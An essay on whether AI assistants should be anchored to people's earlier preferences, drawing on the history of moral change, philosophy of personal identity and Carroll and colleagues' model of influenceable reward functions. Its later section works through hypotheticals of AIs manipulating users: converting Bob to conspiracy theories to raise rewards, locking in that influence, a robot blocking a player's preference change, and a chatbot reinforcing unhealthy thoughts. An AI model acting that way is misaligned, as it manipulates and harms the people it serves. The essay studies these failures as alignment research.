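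The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on British abolition with John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, and the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* discusses her account. Newton felt no scruples as a captain and expressed his horror only after the abolition movement had begun. His case doesn't fit well with the idea that people give up slavery when they learn the facts, because he had seen the inside of slave ships for years and hardly anyone in England knew more about them.

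It is hard to say whether John Newton's ends changed. If he already believed in 1750 that he should love his neighbour, but had not seen that this included the enslaved people in his ship's hold, then an AI anchored to his ends could have let him change his mind about slavery, and might even have raised the matter decades earlier. But if he cared only about people like himself, an AI that shielded his ends from change would have had reason to keep him away from William Wilberforce, the young politician who came to him for advice in 1785 and later led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament.

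Newton changed his own view of slavery, and so did many others. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) reports that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all assumed it could not be changed. A small group of activists in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s, and the campaign spread across the country within a few years. That is far too quick to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones.

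But *The Mobilisation of British Public Opinion Against the Slave Trade and Slavery* follows the whole campaign from 1787 to 1838, and someone who was 20 at the start would have been 71 at the end. By then nearly everyone who had run the country in 1787 was dead. Younger people replacing older ones could explain much of the later change in opinion, though we can't measure how much without surveys.

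Some of the early burst may also have come from people acting on doubts they already had. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown connects its timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he explains why a particular group took up the cause when it did, not when people first thought slavery was wrong. If a person had private doubts from 1770 and signed a petition in 1788, an anchor dated 1780 would already include those doubts.

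Not everyone who reconsidered slavery turned against it. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes an old Protestant consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil. As that consensus broke down, some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully and others defended it in more idealistic terms. Shielding people from the whole debate would have prevented some changes for the worse.

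### What moved people, and what an anchored AI would have let through

Lee and Mutz (2018) point out that researchers know a lot about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's views. The role of political leaders is also unclear. Kiley and Vaisey think the shift among leading politicians helped to move the public, but Pew Research Center (2012) found almost no change in overall support after President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012.

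New facts, or at least new beliefs about facts, probably helped change people's views. Pew cites a 1985 survey in which only 20% of Americans thought homosexuality was something people are born with, while 42% thought it was just how some people preferred to live. Pew links the growth in support to changes in such beliefs. An AI that held only a person's ends fixed would have allowed changes that came from new beliefs about facts.

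The effect of personal contact is harder to study, but there are many individual cases. The Republican senator Rob Portman reversed his position on same-sex marriage after his son came out as gay (Michigan Public, 2013). An AI could hardly have prevented that change without interfering in his relationship with his son. It could more easily have kept Joan from becoming friends with Peter at the office, since she might never have noticed.

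Argument did less to turn slaveholders against slavery than philosophers might hope. In Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes how American slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that enslaved people were happier than northern wage workers, which many of them sincerely believed. She also thinks bias affected opponents of slavery. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights for women immediately, but proposed to free enslaved people so gradually that most would have remained enslaved for decades.

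Anderson may somewhat underrate the role of argument. A slaveholder stood to lose his fortune if he was persuaded, but most Britons who signed petitions owned no slaves, so they could listen more easily. An AI tied to a petitioner's existing goals would probably have let through any argument that started from something he already cared about. It would have had more trouble with an argument that he should care about something new.

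Shame can move people whether or not the cause is good. The New York Review of Books summarises the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that people had long condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery without changing what anyone did, and that change came when people came to see these practices as dishonourable. An AI that shields the person it serves from manipulation would probably have screened out some of this pressure, because a neighbour who makes that person feel dishonourable looks a lot like a manipulator to it.

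Anderson puts the most weight on resistance by the people who were wronged. Enslaved people broke tools, walked off plantations without passes and ran away. They steadily escaped north, while no comparable number of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This was better evidence about enslaved people's happiness than anything the slaveholders wrote. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. She thinks powerful people can tolerate criticism indefinitely as long as they can carry on as usual, so their opponents have to make that difficult.

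Resistance in the colonies also mattered in Britain. After enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled at Christmas 1831, planters falsely accused Baptist missionaries of starting the revolt. Haigh (2020) shows how news of the missionaries' persecution drew British evangelicals into antislavery politics. Historians still disagree about how much the revolts contributed to abolition compared with religion and economics, but Gelien Matthews notes in History Today that abolitionists cited the revolts to justify their demands.

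People who had been enslaved also corrected their allies. According to the Acton Institute, Wilberforce wrote in 1807, the year he won the vote against the slave trade, that enslaved people were not yet capable of enjoying freedom. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of their work after emancipation, and in every case ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

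Anchored AIs look worst under this kind of pressure. If a planter's AI is anchored to his wish to keep the plantation running, it will look for ways around a boycott and help him find people who escape. Even if it hides nothing from him, it can make carrying on so easy that he never has to reconsider. An unanchored AI would do the same until he gave in to the pressure, so the anchor accounts for only part of this harm.

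### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The clearest evidence that persuasion can change an adult's moral attitudes comes from an experiment in Miami, run after the county passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Broockman and Kalla (2016) worked with two LGBT organisations whose canvassers feared a backlash against the law and wanted to reduce prejudice before it came.

The experiment started with a letter inviting 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. Broockman and Kalla randomly split the 1,825 who responded into two groups. Canvassers visited the first group to talk about transgender people and the second to talk about recycling. Only the 501 people across both groups who came to the door received the later surveys. This made the comparison fair, because people who open the door to canvassers may differ from people who don't.

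The conversations lasted about ten minutes. The canvasser introduced themselves, explained that the voter might have to decide whether to repeal the law, asked for the voter's view, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked the voter to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people go through. Fifteen of the 56 canvassers were transgender and told the voters so, but the others were effective too.

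Voters who had this conversation rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a "feeling thermometer" than those who had talked about recycling, and the difference was still there in the last survey, three months later. By comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points from 1998 to 2012.

The effect on support for the law did not appear in the surveys after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", and announced before the next survey that they would define it. With the definition, the first group was 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap remained after an attack advert and was 0.30 after three months.

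In 2014 *Science* published a similar result about canvassing on gay marriage, then withdrew it a few months later. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts that Broockman and Kalla helped expose the problems when they tried to repeat the work, and that their own experiment then suggested the basic claim was right. Still, three months is a short time compared with a life, and nobody can be sure which part of the conversation changed people's views.

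Many people would call this moral growth, but the method alone sounds like something an AI should protect its principal from. Strangers with a political aim arrived uninvited and used a script based on research into how to make attitude change last. An AI that screened out uninvited persuasion would have turned them away. An AI that checked whether the voter would have accepted the influence if she had seen how it worked might have let them in, because the canvassers said what they wanted and showed her the other side. She didn't know about the experiment, but it wasn't what changed her mind.

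The country as a whole has not moved in the direction the canvassers hoped either. According to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*, about four in ten Americans now consider changing one's gender morally acceptable, down from nearly half in 2021.

### If parents control what children hear

Cohort replacement therefore looks like a fairly good safeguard, but it only helps if children hear views their parents didn't choose. However firmly people's AIs hold them to their earlier views, they eventually die, and their children don't have to agree with them.

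AI safety researchers have discussed a scenario in which Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 still teach that the Earth is a few thousand years old. Parents who want to isolate their children today have to check every book, find other families who share their beliefs, and accept that the children may struggle to find work outside the community. AI could remove most of these difficulties. It could write as many good novels with approved values as the parents wanted, teach calculus very well without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If people no longer needed jobs, leaving the mainstream would have few drawbacks for them.

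The parents' fears could also be justified. If AIs learn to tailor persuasion to each person, a child who meets the outside world unprotected might be in danger of value capture. Parents who shielded her would be protecting her much as an anchor to earlier preferences protects an adult, except that they would be preserving their own preferences rather than hers.

Control over what children hear threatens cohort replacement, which works through the views people form when young. Kiley and Vaisey found that most Americans' views on race, gender and abortion were largely settled by 18, so controlling what a child hears before then could determine much of what she thinks afterwards. The GSS answers from 1973 to 1991 show that, even without AI, a society can replace a large part of its adult population without changing its views on homosexuality. If medicine also greatly lengthened lives, the people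 who set the rules might never be replaced.

One reply is that parents would relax once they thought carefully, since few people want their children to believe falsehoods. A sceptic could doubt this, because many people care more about a particular belief than about believing whatever they would believe if they knew more. If an AI told them that their faith was mistaken, they could switch to another AI that didn't.

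An AI that did whatever the parents currently wanted would shield their children just as well as one tied to the parents' earlier preferences, for as long as the parents didn't change their minds. Tying the AI to those earlier preferences makes things worse mainly by removing the chance that the parents relent, as Senator Portman did when his son came out. If the AI kept following a parent's instructions after the parent died, the children would not be free of them even then.

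## Ignorance, addiction and prejudice, and the authority of an earlier self

A child still shielded by her dead parent's AI can complain that she never agreed to it, but Joan can't say that about her 1985 preferences, because they were her own. Whether that gives them any authority over her in 2005 is a separate question, which philosophers often approach through a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

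A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he changes his mind. He says his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to let him revoke the document.

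The document is an anchor with a refresh rate of zero, and the wife has the job of an anchored AI.

### Can the older man release his wife?

Most of us think that anyone who has received a promise can waive it, even if the promise says they can't. Parfit gives the analogy of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order not to. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. We make an exception when something clouds the person's judgement. If a friend has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, he can't release you by begging for one, and Odysseus's crew were right to leave him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. The older Russian has stopped being a socialist, but nothing clouds his judgement.

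His wife can therefore refuse only if she thinks that she made her promise to somebody else, and Parfit finds this understandable. In his view, connections such as memories, intentions and character traits tie a person to her past, and they can be strong or weak. He imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. The connections may by now be so weak that he no longer deserves punishment. The Russian's wife feels that the young man she married, the only person who could release her from her promise, is gone.

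Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same view undermines the young man's side of the arrangement. It implies that a promise can bind only the person who makes it, so if the older man is somebody else, the younger one has given away another man's land. The wife is also twenty years older, so she may be a new self who never promised anything, or she may be the young man's widow, since she made her marriage vows to him. More seriously, Beck argues that the husband keeps some right to release his wife from her promise, because she made it to all of him, and he kept many of his memories and much of his character when his politics changed.

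Beck's objection is a serious problem for anchors. The less the Joan of 2005 resembles the Joan of 1985, the more plausible it is that only the earlier one could cancel the instructions, but the less right the earlier one has to run the later one's life. Parfit's case also relies on the wife's love for the young man. An AI's designers decide which Joan it is loyal to, so they would need some other reason to choose the earlier one.

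### How much weight an old preference has

Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was young, and later lost the desire. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do now partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch, 2013) describes a more careful position, held by the philosopher Krister Bykvist. He doesn't dismiss a preference merely because it is past, but he thinks a preference about another time in your life counts only if you share it at that time, because we should respect the autonomy of the person you are then. The young Russian's wishes for his middle age therefore stop counting when the middle-aged man no longer shares them. The rule also applies to later preferences about earlier times. If an old man is disgusted by the goals he achieved in his youth, his regret doesn't make his youth any worse. Sarch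 thinks this is a mistake.

Bykvist's rule would let Joan write her letter in 2005, but it would also let her give her savings to the fellowship. One could block the transfer by disqualifying preferences that come from manipulation. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) assumes that all the preferences under discussion are autonomous and authentic. That is reasonable because the paper is about a different question, but Joan's AI would have to work out which of her preferences meet that standard.

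Many people want to be married only if they'll still want it when they are, and an anchor could drop a conditional desire like this as soon as the person did. Bykvist points out that ideals are not conditional in this way. He wants to be honest in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and stopped caring about honesty. So an anchor that kept only unconditional desires would let Joan lose interest in cruises and crosswords, but would hold her to her moral views, including the one about Peter.

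Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a compromise. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions on the group's behalf. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average:

$U(a) = \alpha_1U_1(a) + \alpha_2U_2(a) + \dots + \alpha_nU_n(a)$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how highly the self at time *i* values what happens if she chooses *a*, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. (When she isn't sure what will happen, she averages over the possibilities as well.)

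His example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She values independence, and police work offers little of it. But she has read that police recruits tend to become more conformist, so she expects to like the job once it has changed her. To keep things small, give her one past, one present and one future self:

| | Value to her past and present selves | Value to her future self in that job |
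|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 |

If her future self has weight *w*, police work scores $2(1-w) + 18w = 2 + 16w$. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights are, so Aneri should join the police if *w* is above 1/4. With equal weights of 1/3, police work scores about 7.3, which is higher than conservation's 6.

Pettigrew points out a troubling consequence of equal weights. If the choice is between learning to love an oppressive society and making it slightly fairer, the same numbers imply that Aneri should learn to love it. Pettigrew finds this monstrous in some cases and suggests, among other things, giving more weight to selves whose values are close to those of the present self. Beyond that, he thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, and people can mostly set them as they see fit.

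An AI anchored to 1985 gives all the weight to the Joan of 1985, while an AI that follows current wishes gives it all to the present Joan. Pettigrew's rule, which favors values close to those of the present self, might keep Joan from falling into value capture, but it doesn't help much once the recruiter has won her over. Under this rule, in 2003 she should give very little weight to a future Joan who adores the fellowship, however much that Joan would adore it. But by 2005 the Joan who adores it is the present self, and the rule discounts the Joan of 1985 because her values are now distant.

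Pettigrew has another reason to listen to past selves that works better here. He thinks someone who has benefited from her past selves' sacrifices can owe their wishes some weight, much as a student might owe something to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her. Joan's savings exist because earlier Joans went without things, so they have some claim on where the money goes. They gave up nothing to make her 2005 letter possible. The AI could therefore resist the transfer and send the letter without deciding who manipulated whom. But the earlier Joans would have the same claim if she wanted to give her savings to Peter's campaign. The argument also helps little in the Russian's case, because he inherited his land.

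### Ignorance

In 1985 many American parents gave their children aspirin for flu. From 1986 the labels had to warn about Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness that doctors had linked to aspirin in children with flu or chickenpox. If Joan had told her AI in 1985 to keep children's aspirin in the house, an AI anchored to that instruction would have kept buying it after the warning. Had the AI been anchored to the instruction's purpose, it would have thrown the aspirin away, and her earlier self would have been grateful.

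Ignorance is the easiest of the three errors to fix, because the earlier and later Joans want the same thing. Pettigrew's rule also separates values from factual beliefs. It averages a person's values over time but uses only her present beliefs, since those should already reflect what her earlier selves knew. An AI that did the same would allow a good deal of change.

But somebody has to decide what the facts are. Suppose the recruiter persuades Joan that the world will end in 2007 and that only members of the fellowship will survive. She still wants to keep her children safe, as she did in 1985. An AI that combines her old ends with her current beliefs will hand over her savings and enrol the children. To avoid this, it must judge the facts for itself, and Joan then depends on its judgement. Expert opinion wouldn't always have helped her. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality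 as a mental disorder until 1973, so a conscientious AI that relied on expert opinion in 1970 might have tried to correct the views of a tolerant person it served.

Joan's own words also mix facts with ends. When she called gay relationships "unnatural" in 1985, she might have meant that animals don't have them, which is false, or that people shouldn't, which evidence about animals can't refute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of having a ready-made list. If so, an AI can't simply separate Joan's ends from her false beliefs and keep the ends. It would have to guess what ends she would have formed without those beliefs.

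Bykvist sees no reason to expect that the Joans of 1985 and 2005 would agree if they had enough information, so the guess may not be easy. Even when people know all the facts, what they want still depends on their character, and character changes. Sarch adds that tastes and priorities sometimes shift without any new information, possibly for no special reason.

Joan also can't learn some facts in advance, however well informed her AI is. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), points out that you can't learn what a durian tastes like from a description. Some experiences also change what you care about, as having a first child can. A childless person can't work out how good parenthood would be for her, because she doesn't know what it would be like and, if she has a child, she will judge the result with different priorities. Paul suggests that she could instead decide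 based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

In such experiences, facts cannot be separated from ends, because a person acquires the new knowledge and the new ends together. Joan probably learned some things this way in ten years of sharing an office with Peter. If she had read an accurate account of him in 1985, she would have learned the facts but kept her opinion.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Paul and Pettigrew for the case against freezing people's preferences, which is that anchoring someone to her current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. That objection applies mainly to an AI that shields Joan from new experiences. Neither philosopher endorses all change. Pettigrew gives past selves some weight, and Paul's argument applies to joining the fellowship as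 well as to becoming a parent. Joan can't know what membership is like until she joins, and the recruiter could use that point to persuade her.

### Addiction

Suppose that Joan has a brother, Tom, who starts drinking heavily at 30 and stops at 45. If his AI takes its anchor from when he was 25, it will refuse to order whisky all through the bad years. If it takes the anchor from when he was 35, it may keep stocking his cupboard after he is sober, or refuse to help him find a clinic because the man in the record didn't want one. The two AIs can be identical apart from the date. (A therapy chatbot that keeps faith with a depressed client's outlook has the same fault as the second one.)

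Refreshing the anchor only blurs the difference. At 5% a year, fifteen years of drinking would move the anchor set at age 25 about 54% of the way towards what the drinker wants, and Tom would then need years of sobriety to move it back.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggests a better approach in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People can want a drug, but they can also want to want it, or want not to want it, which Frankfurt calls second-order desires. His "unwilling addict" craves the drug but hates the craving, and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. A "willing addict" is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has both desires and doesn't care which one moves him. If Tom is an unwilling addict at 35, his AI could record that he wishes he didn't want to drink, and act on that. The anchor date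 then matters much less. But if Tom is a willing addict, his second-order desires also favor drinking.

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) raises two doubts about relying on such higher-order desires. First, they often change along with first-order desires, as when a new parent comes to want to be someone who puts her child first. After ten years, Tom may likewise have come to accept his drinking. Second, when the two levels conflict, it isn't obvious why the higher one should take priority. Tom could also resolve the conflict by accepting his desire to drink.

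It can be hard to tell a lapse from a real change. Pettigrew's earlier book illustrates this with two people who ask for a priest. Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion, asks because he is terrified on his deathbed. Brenda, also an atheist, is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to Rome that she converts, and she asks after a car crash on the way home. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them, whereas Brenda has really changed. An AI anchored to their earlier preferences would refuse them both. An AI with no anchor would fetch a priest for both, which would be a mistake in Bill's case, but at a deathbed that may be kinder than wrongly refusing Brenda.

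### People who choose to bind themselves

Some people ask in advance to be protected from their later wishes. The best evidence that they value such arrangements comes from psychiatry. During an episode of mania, people with bipolar disorder may spend their savings, wreck their marriages and refuse treatment because they feel wonderful. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well tells doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she objects then.

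Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, ran an internet survey that 932 people in Britain with the diagnosis completed. They analysed the written answers of the 565 who explained their views:

| View of self-binding directives | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 | 82% |
| Ambivalent | 37 | 7% |
| Against | 65 | 12% |

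Among those in favour, 89% said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Opponents worried about practical problems and human rights, and some defended their thinking when unwell as valid. The respondents chose to take part and reported their own diagnoses, so the 82% may not hold for all patients. Most were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mostly missed the views people hold when unwell, which are the ones that would be overruled. Still, these people have experienced both states, and most wanted the decisions they make when well to take priority.

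In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe an experiment on addiction that they ran with a bank in the Philippines and about 2,000 smokers. They offered a special savings account to some of the smokers, chosen at random. A smoker who accepted paid in money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back, and if she failed, the bank gave it to charity.

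Only 11% accepted the offer. But people who received it, including those who refused, were on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The gap remained when the researchers gave surprise tests at twelve months, long after anyone had money at stake. If the offer made no difference to people who refused it, it raised the chance of passing by roughly 27 points among those who accepted ($3/0.11$).

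So binding can help people do what they had already decided to do, and the effect can outlast the binding. But 89% of the smokers turned down the offer. Some may not have had spare cash or trusted the bank, and others probably didn't want to quit. An AI that held every smoker to a wish to stop would bind many people who had refused to be bound.

These arrangements are also much milder than a general anchor. The savings contract covers one habit and ends after six months, and the smoker can still smoke if she is willing to lose the money. A directive applies only during an episode, and the patient can normally rewrite it when she recovers. Pettigrew criticises theories on which people should pick the best plan available and then stick to it whatever they later want. Someone who chose a plan for her whole life would have to follow it until she died, under what he calls "the dead hand of the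 past". The nobleman's document is much closer to such a plan than to the smokers' contracts.

Dementia is a harder case, because the earlier self won't return to review the arrangement. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and wanders half-dressed around his care home. He doesn't mind, but he used to think privacy and propriety were essential to a dignified life. Franklin-Hall argues that if Mr Amato can no longer understand what he used to value and why, he has lost those values without revising them, so they still bear on what is good for him. If he could still reflect on them but no longer cared, his present view would stand.

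This is a sensible condition for letting an earlier self prevail, and it covers severe mania as well as dementia. Joan's new view of Peter clearly stands under it, because she remembers her old view and can explain what was wrong with it. Unfortunately, her views after joining the fellowship may stand too, because she can describe her former life perfectly well and readily says how empty it was.

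### Prejudice

An AI can correct ignorance by giving a person more information, and it can help a man resist an addiction he hates because he wants to be rid of it. Neither approach works if Joan sincerely believes in 1985 that gay relationships are wrong in themselves. She could still believe this after her AI had corrected every false belief she has about gay teachers. Her second-order desires support the view too. She doesn't wish that she minded less, and if she noticed herself warming to Peter, she might see it as a temptation and ask her AI to help her resist.

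Mark Twain described a conscience of this kind in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes he is sinning by helping Jim escape from slavery. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, and feels clean. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, tears up the letter and decides to go to hell. He never concludes that slavery is wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses the case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad principle. An AI that backed the desires Huck wanted to have, instead of his sympathy for Jim, would have sent the letter.

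The nobleman's case also looks different if we change his ideals. Imagine a young man who despises the peasants and is afraid of going soft. He signs a document that will evict them all when he inherits, and has his wife promise never to revoke it. In middle age he comes to see them as people like himself and begs her to tear it up. Parfit's argument applies equally well here, because the young man considered his contempt essential to who he was, and she may have married him for it. But hardly anyone would want her to refuse. Much of the original story's appeal probably comes from our liking the young man's politics, or from our sympathy for the peasants, who benefit if she keeps her promise in the original and if she breaks it in this version.

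Prejudice differs from the other two errors because it harms other people, as the peasants also show. Tom's drinking mostly harms Tom, and it is debatable whether Tom at 25 may decide for Tom at 35. But no earlier self has a right to decide that other people should suffer. So an AI might reasonably give the Joan of 1985 some say over Joan's money and health, but none over how Joan treats Peter.

However, an anchor that covered only Joan's own affairs would let the AI help her bring in her friends, as the recruiter wants. It might be better to let the earlier self stop the AI from harming others but never make it harm them. But the Joan of 1985 thought that gay teachers harmed children, so she would have used this power against Peter. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves whose values are impermissible, but in 1985 the people deciding which values were impermissible might well have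 agreed with Joan.

### The earlier self was shaped too

Other people shaped Joan's earlier self as well as her later one. She got her view of homosexuality from her parents, her church and her neighbours, some of whom may have been as calculating as the recruiter. If she set up a new anchor in 2006, it would protect the recruiter's influence against her children's efforts to get her out.

Philosophers have studied a special case of this, called adaptive preferences, in which people's preferences adjust to a bad situation. The term comes from Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, adaptive preferences form without the person noticing, unlike the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have. If we judge a society by whether people get what they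 want, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't count as a loss, because he no longer wants them.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks on her head at a kiln in southern India for some 45 years. The kiln paid men more and promoted only men to easier work. Jayamma didn't protest, or even seem to think this was worth getting upset about. An AI anchored to her preferences would have helped her find more of the same work, and might have turned away an organiser who came to tell the women that they deserved equal pay. Nussbaum proposes judging people's situations by a list of what everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and take part in politics, regardless of what they have learned to put up with.

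In *Adaptive Preferences and Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against treating such women as if they had no real preferences. Many of them are making the best of bad options. A woman who eats last may care about her health but know that her place in the family depends on giving way. Khader counts a preference as adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we'd expect it to change in better ones. She wants aid workers to discuss such preferences with the people who hold them, not simply overrule them.

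By that standard, a person's earlier preferences deserve less deference if she formed them when she had few options and has since gained more. An AI could check some of this by recording what jobs were open to her and what the law allowed her to do when she gave an instruction, and asking her again when these change. Deciding whether a particular influence on her was legitimate is harder.

Peter might have had an AI in 1985 too. He could have told it that he had no interest in marrying and didn't want anyone at work to know about him, and asked it to turn down invitations that might give him away. He might have meant all of it, because no state would have let him marry and his neighbours at the school gate, including Joan, didn't want men like him near their children. If his AI still held him to those instructions in 2005, it would refuse to help him plan the wedding that Joan was writing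 to her representative about.

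## What formal models show about anchoring

Peter's AI would fail him because it judges his life in 2005 by what he wanted in 1985. Some researchers have modelled arrangements like this mathematically so they can work out what an anchored AI would do. One model describes a single person and an AI that can change what that person wants. Another describes a population whose AIs keep drawing people back towards views they used to hold.

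### A reward function that can change

AI researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average. The reward function, which represents what people want, never changes.

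Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their model has five parts:

$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$

*S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ covers whatever affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score she would give in cognitive state $\theta$ if the AI took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and the world moved to $s_{t+1}$. *T* gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action, so the AI's actions can change the cognitive state from which she scores them.

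The Joans of 1985 and 2005 are in two different cognitive states. They would score the letter about Peter differently, so no policy is best by both their standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose whose scores count. An anchor is one way to choose. In their terms it is the initial-reward objective:

$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$

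Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, *H* is the number of steps it plans for, and $E_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under that policy. The symbol $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the start. Every later event gets the score she would have given it then, however much she has changed since. This is an anchor with a refresh rate of zero, and it always overrules her present wishes. Scoring each step by her cognitive state at that step ($\theta_0$, then $\theta_1$, and so on) instead gives the real-time objective, which describes an AI that follows her current wishes.

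The initial-reward objective can still give an AI reasons to change a person, or to stop her from changing, even though her later opinions don't count toward its score.

### Bob, Charlie and the kitchen

Bob can be in a natural state or an influenced one. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He gives these scores:

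| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI plans three steps ahead. By real-time scores, doing nothing earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes those scores converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back. A real-time AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the original person ever could.

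This can happen even when both versions of a person would prefer the AI to do nothing. In another example, the original person gives a reward of 5 if the AI does nothing and 0 if it interferes, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. The AI interferes anyway, because repeated interference brings rewards of 20 from the changed person, while doing nothing brings rewards of only 5 from the original.

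Anchoring the AI to Bob's earlier preferences protects him if those preferences date from his natural state. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps then scores −300, so the AI leaves him alone. But if the anchor date falls after someone has converted him, the same three steps score 300 and doing nothing scores −300. The AI therefore shows him conspiracy theories for as long as it runs, although he would recover within one step if it stopped. If he recovered by chance, the AI would convert him again, even though he would by then hate the idea. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", a term they use for one person's interactions with an AI and distinguish from the lock-in of a whole society's values.

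Updating the anchor may not free him either. If the developers ask Bob every month what he wants, he tells them to carry on, because he is still under the AI's influence. Updating helps only if the person's current view can change independently of the AI.

Charlie's case is closer to a product someone might build. A developer learns what Charlie likes a therapy chatbot to say, then trains the chatbot on simulated conversations to satisfy those preferences over the long run. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. Most people start therapy because something is wrong, so the start of therapy is a bad time to anchor to for nearly every client.

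In these two cases the AI preserves a bad starting point, but it can also get in the way of a harmless change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who, at first, only enjoys serving finished soups. Doing a task makes him like it more. If $\theta$ is how much he likes delivering onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, each delivery moves it to $(1+\theta)/2$, so the first one takes him from 0 to 0.5. One day he is on the far side of the kitchen and notices that he could carry an onion back with almost no extra effort, which would help the score. The robot has a reason to block his way, because a player who likes onions will serve fewer soups, and soups are what he originally cared about. It does this because it is the best way to satisfy the preferences he started with, even though nobody programmed it to keep him from changing. Joan's AI might similarly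 find reasons for her to see less of Peter.

### Derek the poet

Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, is stranger. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he can't stand the life.

An AI anchored to the ambitious Derek's preferences gets him to write and keeps him writing. His original self rates this outcome highly. His later self, who has to live with it, rates it −10 at every step, but the AI would do the same thing however low that rating was. The AI wasn't trying to change his preferences, but giving him what he wanted at the start turns him into someone who doesn't want it.

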